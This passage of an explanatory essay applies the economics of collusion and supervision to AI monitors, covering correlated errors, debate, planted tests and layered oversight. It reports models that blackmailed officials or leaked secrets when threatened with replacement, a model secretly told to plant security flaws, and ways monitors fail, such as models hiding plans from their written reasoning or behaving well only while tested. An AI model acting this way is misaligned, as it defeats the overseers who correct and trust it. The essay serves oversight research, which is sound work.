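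Friendship can have the same effect, and so can freedom from public criticism, which a firm may grant an agency as long as the agency causes it no trouble. A firm can also reward an agency indirectly, by contributing to the campaigns of politicians who have influence over the agency. Laws can restrict some of this, and an American law of 1978 limited former senior officials' contacts with their old agencies. But such laws are hard to enforce, and a strict ban on officials moving to industry would make it harder for the government to hire people who understand the industry.

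A deal paid in these favours is easier to enforce than one paid in cash. No court will enforce a bribe, so the parties need another way to hold each other to the deal. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), stable collusion requires a way to detect cheating and a credible way to punish it. A company that renews its supervisor's contract every year can see whether she has published a damaging report and, if she has, let the contract lapse.

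For this reason, Tirole argued that long relationships help coalitions hold together. He thought this might explain why organisations use outside consultants and why some civil servants move from post to post. Part of his evidence came from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a public accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly in France. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers had great trouble finding out from the foremen what went on in the workshops. This suggests that supervisors often protect the people they watch, but the foremen may have done so out of sympathy or to keep the peace, without any deal.

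A renewed contract can also be worth more to the supervisor than *kG*, a limit that assumes the company bears the full cost of whatever it gives her. If the company has to employ a supervisor anyway, choosing a friendly one may cost it nothing. Suppose the contract is worth 20 more to her than her next best job, and she expects to lose it if she reports the defect. With *k* = 0.9, the company can also offer her a bribe worth up to 9 to her, so an outside reward for reporting has to exceed 29. This is nearly all of the 30 that concealment costs outside parties. If someone other than the company decided whether to renew her contract, the reward would only have to exceed 9.

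Control over access can also discourage honesty. An outside evaluator who needs the developer's permission to study an AI system may lose future work if she publishes an unwelcome finding, even if someone else pays her.

### How far the model applies to AI supervisors

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the economics of delegation also applies between AI systems. They consider an AI system that divides a task among several others and combines their answers. It can't see everything the others do, because each works from different material, a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. The other systems' goals may also conflict with the task.

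Rauba and colleagues propose the economists' two remedies, restricting what agents can do and rewarding the desired behaviour. They illustrate the second with a mine owner who can't see how hard his worker digs. Paying the worker a $100 bonus whenever he finds gold raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the owner wants the gold, just as a company with a disloyal agent wants the report.

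In this set-up the supervising AI is the principal, so there is no one above it to betray, and the paper doesn't model side payments. Tirole's three levels require adding a company or regulator that relies on the supervising AI's reports. The argument about hidden information then also applies to the supervisor. When it reports finding nothing, the people above it may be unable to tell whether that is true.

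It is less clear what could bribe an AI supervisor, since it would have to want something the other side could provide. Rauba and colleagues cite simulated tests in which models threatened with replacement blackmailed officials or leaked confidential information to competitors. If a supervisor had a similar tendency, a promise to keep using it might work as a bribe, much like a renewed contract. But because these tests only show how models behaved under a threat, they don't establish that a model would stay silent in exchange for a benefit, or that a larger reward for honesty would prevent this.

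The paper also answers the objection that language models may not be rational in the economists' sense. It argues that rationality is a simplification for people too, and that it may suit language models better because developers train them to optimise an objective. This answers only part of the objection, because a model that scored well in training may not weigh every later offer on a single scale, and without such a scale *k* has no stable value. Rauba and colleagues themselves say that the notion of a contract is ill-defined for language models, and that training rewards haven't stopped models from developing self-preservation goals. A developer can train a supervisor to report more often, but can't infer from Tirole's condition that a reward of 6 will outweigh a bribe worth 5.

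The same doubt applies to *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which proposes paying AI-controlled machines for honesty. The machines put down deposits and can report collusion anonymously for a reward. The paper proves that reporting pays better than colluding if the deposit meets a certain condition. The proof assumes that the machines choose whatever pays them most, and whether real AI systems would respond to deposits in this way is an empirical question.

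A company that runs its own AI supervisor doesn't need to bribe it, because it can change the supervisor's instructions, retrain it or replace it with a more lenient one. The cost of doing so has little to do with *G*. An outside reward would therefore have to go to the people who configure the supervisor and decide who sees its reports. Tirole's condition applies to them much as it does to the factory engineer, because the company can affect their salaries and careers.

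An AI supervisor may also stay silent without any deal, as the pricing agents on the marketplace kept prices high without agreeing to. No reward for the people in charge is guaranteed to prevent this. Reducing what the agent can gain from a single act of concealment is more dependable, because it limits the damage no matter why the supervisor stays silent.

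## What a second supervisor changes

Suppose the manufacturer's disloyal agent hides a defect again, but two supervisors now hold the same test results. Either could expose the defect, so the agent has to bribe both. It still gains only 10 from the concealment, so it can offer each supervisor 5. Because a bribe loses half its value in the transfer (*k* = 0.5), each offer is worth only 2.5 to the supervisor. The company promises a reward to whichever supervisor reports first. If one stays silent, the other can collect the whole reward, so a reward above 2.5 is enough to prevent the deal, whereas with a single supervisor it had to exceed 5.

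Offering more to one supervisor doesn't help the agent, because the other then gets less and has more reason to report. With five supervisors, the reward would only have to exceed 1, but the company would have to pay five salaries.

All of this depends on the supervisors acting separately. If they bargain with the agent as a pair, they compare a joint bribe worth 5 with the single reward for reporting, so the reward must again exceed 5.

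### Setting supervisors against each other

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) shows how to get the same protection without actually paying a reward. It adds a second supervisor to Tirole's model, and both supervisors see the same evidence and report at the same time. If the reports agree, each supervisor gets only her wage. If they differ, the one who told the truth can prove it, so she gets a reward and the liar gets a punishment, such as prison.

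In the defect example, take a bribe worth 2.5 to each supervisor, a reward of 3, and a punishment as bad as losing 4. Each supervisor then faces these payoffs:

| | The other reports the defect | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| She reports the defect | 0 | 3 |
| She stays silent | −1.5 | 2.5 |

Each supervisor does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have been better off staying silent. Since their reports agree, the company never has to pay the reward of 3. The scheme works only if the reward and the punishment are each larger than the bribe.

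It also needs supervisors who can't talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée consider this reasonable for a government or a large corporation, which has many supervisors to choose from, but they accept that collusion becomes more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly. Two supervisors who share an office and review the same agent every month have plenty of chances to agree to collude.

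When the agent is loyal and the company itself pays for silence (*k* = 0.9), adding a second supervisor cuts the first-to-report reward needed from 9 to 4.5. A second supervisor helps much less against favours that cost the company nothing. If each supervisor also stands to lose a contract worth an extra 20 to her, the reward has to exceed 24.5, compared with 29 for a single supervisor. This is because the company has to divide its money between the two supervisors but can threaten each with the loss of her whole contract.

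### A second supervisor who comes only sometimes

Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that the prisoner's dilemma, though it works well, isn't used everywhere because of the cost of doubling the staff. They therefore ask whether the principal could send the second supervisor only some of the time and make up for it with harsher punishment.

Adding a second supervisor doesn't prevent bribery if the principal sends one supervisor, sometimes sends another to follow up, and tells neither of them who came first. The agent can bribe both, and since neither gives the other away, nobody is ever punished, however harsh the punishment would have been. Telling them their positions doesn't help either. The follow-up supervisor then knows that her predecessor lied, and she asks for a bribe as large as the reward for exposing him. The agent can afford this because the first supervisor, expecting her to take the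 bribe too, will have accepted very little.

The principal can deter collusion by telling the follow-up supervisor her position only some of the time, and not letting the agent know whether she has been told. When she knows, she holds out for a larger bribe than it makes sense for the agent to offer, and she exposes her predecessor, who now has a real chance of going to prison. Bribes keep their full value in this model. If the agent gains 10 from concealment, the follow-up comes half the time, and the principal tells her half the time, a reward of 9 deters collusion as long as the punishment is worse than losing 21. If both supervisors always came, a reward and a punishment each slightly above 5 would be enough.

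These results assume that the reward can't exceed what the agent gains by concealment. With a larger reward, the agent and a supervisor could profit by staging a violation and sharing the money.

Kofman and Lawarrée had the US tax authority in mind. A congressional committee had investigated bribery and cover-ups among the agency's senior managers, but outside investigations are almost impossible because the law keeps tax returns inside the Treasury Department. Sending in a second insider was an alternative to an outside investigation.

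The problem is simpler when outsiders can inspect the work. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), by the same two economists, distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager they check, from external auditors, who are expensive but don't collude. Even occasional checks by an honest outsider can be enough. An external auditor who rechecks a random quarter of the manufacturer's products would provide the one in four chance of discovery that made a fine of 24 enough to keep a lone supervisor honest. This assumes the auditor is honest, but a field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses and pays them.

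Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) also find that the harshest possible deterrence isn't desirable, because the more a manager stands to lose from a report, the larger the bribe he will offer to prevent it. Suppose the government fines the manufacturer's agent 10 for every hidden defect that is exposed, and the fine comes out of the budget the agent controls. The supervisor's silence is then worth 20 to the agent, and the reward for a lone supervisor has to exceed 10 instead of 5.

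### Dividing the evidence

Supervisors can also divide the work instead of duplicating it. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that when regulators are all self-interested, splitting tasks and monitoring methods among them can leave each with less discretion to abuse. One reason, according to Kofman and Lawarrée's summary of related work by the same pair, is that information has increasing returns in private deals, so a regulator who knows twice as much can do more than twice as much damage by selling her silence.

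The 1999 result covers regulators who make only safe offers, meaning corrupt proposals that the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. It doesn't establish that separation helps against a regulator who risks an offer that only some firms would accept.

In the defect example, the effect of a second supervisor depends heavily on how the evidence is divided. Suppose one supervisor sees the laboratory tests and the other sees the customer complaints. If either set proves the defect, the agent must bribe both supervisors, and a reward above 2.5 for the first to report is enough. But if it takes both sets to prove the defect, the agent only has to bribe one supervisor and can spend the whole 10 on her. The company then has to promise each supervisor more than 5, so an honest report costs it over 10 in total, twice as much as with one supervisor who sees everything. A company that wanted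 weak oversight could split the evidence this way and call it separation of powers.

### Advocates for opposite sides

Even without bribes, a lone investigator may have no reason to look at both sides of a question. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) sets out to explain this problem, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the argument.

A regulator might have to decide whether to tighten the safety limits on a product, relax them or leave them alone. Evidence of danger supports tightening, and evidence that the limits are needlessly strict supports relaxing. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, she leaves the limits as they are. She hires an investigator, but she can tie his pay only to the decision, not to the evidence itself, because nobody could verify afterwards what he had found.

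If the investigator finds evidence on both sides, the two findings cancel out, and he earns the same as if he had found nothing. Suppose each search costs him 1 and has an even chance of success. He then has a 50% chance of changing the decision if he searches one side, and the same chance if he searches both, since he must find evidence on exactly one. The second search costs him 1 and doesn't raise his chance of a bonus, so no bonus for changing the limits, however large, will get him to search both sides. If the regulator instead pays him for leaving the limits alone, he can earn that by doing nothing.

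The regulator can solve this by using two advocates, one who looks only for danger and one who looks only for needless strictness. Each earns a bonus of 4 if the decision goes his way. When both search, each has a one in four chance of finding something while the other finds nothing, so on average the bonus just covers his search cost of 1. The regulator therefore pays an average of 2 for both searches, which is what they cost.

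Beniers and colleagues point out that when the search takes time, one advocate may find evidence while the other is still looking. The other can then only restore the status quo, and she'll give up unless she gets paid for that too. But then she sometimes gets paid when neither side has found anything. Suppose there is an 80% chance that evidence exists for each side, and a round of searching costs 1 and finds existing evidence half the time. With two rounds, the contract that keeps both advocates searching pays each of them, on average, 1.4 more than their search costs.

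If one advocate finishes both of his rounds before the other starts, that surplus falls to 0.2 each, because the regulator can adjust the second advocate's contract to what the first has found. But the process takes twice as long. Government budgets in most European countries follow a similar order, in which the spending ministries argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut.

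The model excludes bribery, and the advocates in it can neither forge nor hide evidence. If a company could bribe them, opposition would give less protection than duplication, because only one of the two advocates is looking for danger and the company could spend its whole 10 on her. The advocates find out more than a neutral investigator would, but the company would need to bribe only one person in either case.

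### Debate between AI models

AI debate applies the same idea to language models. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers can train the debaters to win, so each is rewarded for finding flaws in the other's case. If the question is whether a product is safe, one debater might cite 40 tests that it passed, and the other might point out that the laboratory ran 41. The judge might never have noticed the missing test alone, but can see why it matters once a debater points it out.

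An older economic model helps explain who benefits from this. As Beniers and colleagues recount, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts distinguished sophisticated decision makers, who ask why an interested party has kept quiet about something, from unsophisticated ones, who know only what the parties tell them. An unsophisticated decision maker is more likely to learn the facts when several parties with conflicting interests address her. A judge who knows much less than the AI models in front of her is similar to this unsophisticated decision maker.

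But language models can make things up, unlike the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. A debater might invent or misquote a test result, so the judge needs some way to check. In a long technical argument, she may go by which side sounds more convincing. Training the debaters to win then makes them more persuasive without making her more accurate.

A judge's accuracy after a debate also means little until it is compared with her accuracy with a single adviser. If she believes whatever a lone adviser tells her, and the experimenters toss a coin to decide whether the adviser defends the right answer or the wrong one, she will be right half the time. If the adviser may choose which answer to defend, and knows the right one 90% of the time, she will be right 90% of the time. A debate that gets her to 75% is better than the first arrangement but worse than the second.

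Neither comparison quite fits a loyal agent, which would argue for whatever answer suits its company. A judge who trusted it would be right only when the correct answer suited the company. Debate could help most here, because one side argues for the customers. But if the company trains both debaters, it can train the customers' side to argue badly, and two copies of one model may share blind spots that neither will mention.

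### Planted violations

A supervisor may also not bother to look. Kofman and Lawarrée set this problem aside by assuming that supervision takes no effort, but it is the main subject of Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010). In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and is too busy to check the till herself, so she employs Bob to count it every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting that there was none, he will give whichever report earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but he still has no reason to count.

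Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He can't know which report will earn him his wage unless he counts the money.

The manufacturer could similarly plant fake defects in some of the test files. Say the supervisor needs a payment of at least 1 to make checking a file worth the effort. If one file in ten contains a fake, she has to get at least 10 for catching it, because a supervisor who never looks and always reports a clean file misses the payment only one time in ten. If one file in a hundred does, she has to get at least 100. Rarer tests therefore need larger payments, and if the manufacturer can't pay more than 20 for a catch, it has to plant a fake in at least one file in 20. Rahman allows unlimited payments in his main results, but he calls that assumption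 arguably unrealistic and treats the results as a benchmark.

Under Ann's contract, Bob loses his wage if he reports a waiter for stealing from the till on a night when Ann has taken nothing. This causes no trouble in Rahman's model, where the workers know that somebody is watching and do as they're told, so the only violations are the ones the owner ordered. But real products also have defects that nobody planted. The manufacturer would do better to pay the supervisor for every defect she can prove, planted or not, which is safe as long as she can't forge the proof.

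Organisations have long used such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto its baggage inspectors' screens. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the American border to see whether the patrols would notice. Police departments have dropped wallets full of marked money near randomly selected officers to see how many would hand them in with all the money still there.

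Police departments have also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer them protection for a fee. This kind of test works against bribery. Suppose a supervisor receives offers worth 5 to her, and one offer in five is a test. If the punishment for accepting a fake offer is worse than losing 20, she loses on average by accepting, because her expected gain is four fifths of 5, or 4, and her expected loss is more than one fifth of 20, which is also 4. She would then turn bribes down even without a reward for honesty.

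Rahman acknowledges a notable weakness in his contract. If the agent knows which files are fake, it can tell the supervisor, who can then collect her pay without working. He shows that a different payment scheme can remove an agent's incentive to volunteer this information, but with only one agent, the scheme can't stop the supervisor from buying it. With two agents, a collusion-proof scheme becomes possible.

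Rahman argues that the worker can't run the tests himself, because he would have to tell himself to slack off occasionally to give the monitor something to catch, and he would save money by ignoring that instruction. A company with a loyal agent has a stronger version of the same conflict, because it would choose the planted defects and pay the supervisor, and it would gain whenever she missed a real one. Somebody outside the company therefore has to plant the defects and keep the list of them, which is difficult if the company controls the files.

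### Who guards the last guardian

If every supervisor needs a supervisor, the chain never ends. Rahman avoids this by dividing a supervisor's departures from her instructions into two groups. Some change what she reports in some situation, so a well-chosen test can detect them and her pay can discourage them. Others never change her reports, so she still catches everything she should, as when she skips the covering letters but finds the same defects. She might depart from that routine too, but the same reasoning applies, and the argument ends because she has only a limited number of things she could do.

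Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for work on the design of economic institutions, was more cautious about clever incentives. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), he rejected the claim that a good set of rules enforces itself. That claim holds only if people choose among the moves that the rules permit. For example, Kofman and Lawarrée's supervisors tell the truth as long as they don't talk to each other, but somebody has to keep them from talking.

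The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz replied that guards could watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. This works if watching a guard is enough to keep him honest.

Bribery makes that less certain. If guard 1 wants to steal the treasure, he has to bribe guard 2, who would report the theft, and guard 3, who would report guard 2. He doesn't have to bribe anyone else, because he watches guard 3 himself. The circle avoids an endless chain of guards, but it protects against guard 1 only as well as two supervisors who can each expose him, and it fails if all three guards collude.

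Hurwicz also described a real chain of corrupt guardians. The members of an agency took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share on to their own. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. They weren't elected, and Hurwicz didn't assume they were especially virtuous. Exposing the scheme advanced their careers and protected them from blame for it. A corrupt chain can therefore end at anyone who gains more by exposing it than by joining it, although the people inside the chain have reason to keep such a person out.

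Some guardians are honest. Hurwicz called them "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power, money or public respect to discourage it in others. He thought they were rare but could be found, among judges for instance. An AI agent that refuses unlawful orders would meet only half of this description, because it would avoid wrongdoing itself but have no means of deterring the people who gave the orders.

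Some enforcement doesn't need a guardian to be present. Hurwicz mentions car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The nearest equivalent for the manufacturer's agent would be a complaints archive that it can't alter, whatever its instructions. But whoever can change the archive's permissions has to be guarded too.

In a democracy, the chain can end with the voters. If the police and the elected officials above them are corrupt, voters can throw the officials out, and the next ones have a reason to keep the police honest. The police in turn protect the voters. This works only if voters find out what happened and care enough to act, and customers who have each lost 0.01 to a hidden defect may do neither. Hurwicz also assumed free elections, which a leader who seizes power with loyal agents can abolish.

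## AI supervisors that make the same mistakes as the systems they check

A supervisor can be wrong even if nobody has bribed it. If the manufacturer's agent wrongly concludes from the laboratory's results that a crack in a part is within tolerance, an AI supervisor running on the same language model may well make the same mistake, and the part would then go to customers.

Models often share mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. Shared mistakes also make a second supervisor less useful. Two supervisors are harder to bribe than one, but the second catches the first one's honest mistakes only if their mistakes tend to differ.

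### How often two supervisors miss the same act

Say each of two supervisors misses a harmful act with probability *q*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *q*². If they always miss the same acts, both miss it with probability *q*. The correlation *r* between their misses places the pair between these extremes:

P(both miss) = *q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

Because *q*(1 − *q*) is the difference between *q* and *q*², the chance that both supervisors miss a harmful act rises from *q*² at *r* = 0, where their misses are independent, to *q* at *r* = 1, where they miss the same acts. With *q* = 0.10, that chance is 1% at *r* = 0, 5.5% at *r* = 0.5 and 10% at *r* = 1. At *r* = 0.5, the second supervisor misses 55% of the harmful acts that the first one misses.

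The correlation between pairs doesn't settle how often three or more supervisors miss the same act. A simple assumption is that with probability *r* they all give the same verdict, and that otherwise each judges independently. All *n* of them then miss the act with probability *rq* + (1 − *r*)*qⁿ*, which gives these figures for *q* = 0.10:

| Supervisors | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
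| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 10% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 5.0% | 10% |

At *r* = 0.5, a third copy of the model barely helps, and the next seven do almost nothing, but this result rests on a pessimistic assumption. A standard model, the beta-binomial, instead assumes that harmful acts vary smoothly in how hard they are to recognise. Under that model, about 3.9% of harmful acts would get past all three copies, and about 1.3% would get past all ten. If the ten supervisors were independent, only one harmful act in ten billion would get past them all.

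Copies of one model don't behave quite identically, because their answers contain some randomness and they may read different files. A company should find out how often its copies disagree before it pays for more of them.

### Judges that favour similar models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mistakes of language models overlap. Raw agreement is a poor measure because it makes accurate models look alike. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%.

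Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), corrects for this. It compares how often two models choose the same option with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would, if their wrong answers fell evenly across the wrong options:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly would agree on about 64% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is about 0.3, compared with 0 for unrelated models. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

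CAPA differs from the *r* in the joint-miss formula because it treats two models that give different wrong answers as disagreeing, whereas two supervisors that overlook the same defect for different reasons have both missed it.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves, using 8,707 questions from a difficult test covering 14 fields. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

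Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although on the multiple-choice version Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

Models similar to a judge may also get higher marks because they are more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks then fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained significant for all nine judges. It was generally weaker for the larger ones.

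Earlier studies had found that AI judges prefer their own answers, so some public rankings of models exclude the model that acts as judge. The new result suggests that excluding the judge isn't enough, probably because a judge without an answer key relies on what it learned in training and accepts another model's wrong answer when it would have given the same one. An AI supervisor that decides whether a crack is within tolerance also has to judge without an answer key.

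Differences between models also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues had small models label the training data for larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, and it rose more when the pair's mistakes differed more. The small models answered some questions correctly that the large models got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the large models were trained on the small models' labels instead, they answered 42% of those questions correctly. A less capable supervisor can therefore contribute knowledge that a stronger model lacks.

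### Better models and more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even after the correction for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different internal architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

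These models date from early 2025 or before, and all the questions were multiple choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which appeared a few months later, found the same pattern in 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. It instead measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in over 99.8% of those cases.

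AI models still often made the same mistakes in late 2026. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

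This study measured one group of models on one country's law. It didn't test whether the overlap grows with capability, so the evidence for Goel and colleagues' upward trend still dates from 2025, although the overlap itself clearly persists.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If any one of them could have stopped the agent, an error would have got past them all only 1.6% of the time. That is a good result, though letting every supervisor stop the agent also produces more false alarms. It is still far worse than the result for 15 independent models with 80% accuracy, which would practically never all be wrong.

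A supervisor may do worse still if it sees the agent's answer before forming its own. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how a model takes up answers from other systems. If two systems are wrong equally often, the one whose wrong answers the model already finds plausible does more harm. This suggests asking the supervisor for its own reading of the laboratory results before showing it the agent's report.

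### A supervisor that caught its own model's mistakes

Multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to live supervision. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested supervisors on AI agents that do office work for a simulated online retailer, such as paying refunds and adjusting stock. The agents made honest mistakes, such as missing a memo that changed a delivery date.

Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the work so far and could replace the action with another, but only once per run. It didn't know whether the run was going to fail. Canale and Soulis then restored the simulation to the point of the replacement and had the same agent continue from there, five times with the new action and five times with the original. They compared the two success rates so that the supervisor got no credit for preventing mistakes the agent would have corrected anyway.

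The test had 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. The net score is the average gain in success over all 87 runs, in percentage points, after a charge of 5 points for each intervention:

| Supervisor | Net score | Gain on failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
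| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

All five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but they had more trouble correcting failures than detecting them. False alarms did little harm in this simulation because the agent usually completed the task anyway.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well as a supervisor even though it was also the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs. Even if it had completely rescued the other 21 runs, it must have raised the success rate on its own runs by about 15 points on average to reach its score. Canale and Soulis kept only tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts, so these failures were recurring.

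This is a counterexample to the idea that a model can't supervise itself. The agents may have failed mostly by overlooking something, and a supervisor that examines one action at a time can notice a memo that an agent missed in the middle of a 66-step job. The two best supervisors also wrote several times as much at each check as the others. A second look probably helps less when the model has read everything but believes something false about it, which is closer to what Goel and colleagues measured.

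GPT-6.1 Sol came last here, although it was among the best at explaining failures afterwards. When Canale and Soulis showed it the completed failing runs and told it they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised live. As a live supervisor, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, and the agent could then repeat its mistake. A company that chooses a supervisor for its skill in investigating past incidents may therefore end up with a poor live supervisor.

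Thirteen models from seven developers took part in that investigation test, and none of them succeeded on five of the 62 failures. Those five don't necessarily show a shared blind spot, because some failures may need more than one correction. The study used one simulation and a small sample, and the gap between the two best supervisors is too small to be meaningful.

### Combining the scores of many supervisors

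In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) combine supervisors' scores rather than trying to make the supervisors independent. They adjust the weight given to these scores according to how often harm occurs.

The agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or referring the matter to a person. Each supervisor scores every option, and the system adds up how far the supervisors' scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback. This sum is the penalty. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

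usefulness − *λ* × penalty

where *λ* sets how cautious the system is. After a harmful outcome *λ* rises, and after a harmless one it falls slightly. With a target of harm in at most 5% of decisions, one harmful outcome raises *λ* by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it.

Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* decisions, the average rate of harm is at most the target plus (*L* + 1)/*n*. *L* is the distance from the starting value of *λ* to the value at which the system always takes the fallback, divided by the step size of the adjustments. If *L* is 10 and the target is 5%, the bound is about 8.7% after 300 decisions and 5.4% after 3,000. The proof doesn't require the supervisors' errors to be independent, since the system becomes more cautious whenever their combined judgement lets harm through.

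The test of the method used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw into the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the solutions, and each copy saw four randomly chosen files from the project. Always using the most thorough solution solved 29.0% of the problems but let in a flaw 55.0% of the time. Always using the most basic solution solved 12.0% and let in no flaws. With a target of 5%, the combined system let in flaws 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems, so it lost most of the gain from using the more thorough solutions.

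In a version with OpenAI's models and the same target, one supervisor let flaws through 7.1% of the time, three did so 5.9% of the time and ten 4.7%. Extra copies helped modestly, but these figures are weak evidence of how correlated the copies were, because the system adjusts *λ* to approach the target however many supervisors it has.

The guarantee has two conditions that matter for a loyal agent. First, somebody has to observe the harm afterwards. If the manufacturer conceals its defects, the system records harmless outcomes and becomes less cautious. Second, the supervisors must score a harmful action differently from the fallback. If all ten copies rate selling a defective part as safe as a recall, the penalty is zero, and no value of *λ* will stop the sale. If they score the two only slightly differently, *λ* has to be so high that it also blocks much useful work. Overman and Bayati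 also say that the method suits long-run rates of harm better than very rare catastrophes.

### Layers that read the same evidence

Supervisors can also fail together because they look at the same thing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, calls the places where one can watch an AI system "oversight surfaces". UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* names four of them:

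- internal activations, the computations inside the model;
- chain-of-thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works;
- external actions, such as sending an email or changing a file;
- communication between AI systems.

Suppose 20% of an agent's harmful plans leave no trace in its written reasoning, and a supervisor that reads the reasoning catches 90% of the rest. That supervisor misses 28% of harmful plans overall. Three such supervisors together still miss just over 20%, even if their mistakes on the visible plans are independent. If the company instead combines one supervisor with a crude check of the raw test files that misses half of all harmful acts for unrelated reasons, only 14% get past both. The crude check helps more than two extra supervisors would because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes down.

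Written reasoning is currently the most informative of these signals, according to *Loss of Oversight* (2026), the AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which is based partly on interviews with 25 experts. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that this reasoning may become unreadable or stop reflecting what drives a model's decisions, and that the most advanced models can increasingly manage without it. If that happens, every layer that reads the reasoning will weaken at once.

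The other things a supervisor can monitor also have gaps. An agent's actions reveal a lot when the harm is obvious, but leaving one test out of a summary doesn't look criminal. Developers have started to use simple tools that read internal activations, but more advanced ones are still experimental. When several agents share a job, their reasoning is spread over separate records, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a reviewer won't find all of it in any single log.

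Supervisors that watch different surfaces can still fail for the same reason. A model that recognises a test may behave well in both its actions and its written reasoning until the test is over. A new design that stores memories and exchanges messages in a form people can't read would affect several surfaces at once. In his own summary of the report, Taylor lists which monitoring methods are likely to fail together as a question for further research.

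Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping some of the most informative surfaces out of training. If a developer trains a model until a monitor no longer flags its reasoning, the model may have stopped making bad plans or may only have stopped writing them down. The monitor can't distinguish these cases, so the developer needs another source of evidence that was kept out of training and is unlikely to fail for the same reason.

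### Finding a supervisor that errs differently

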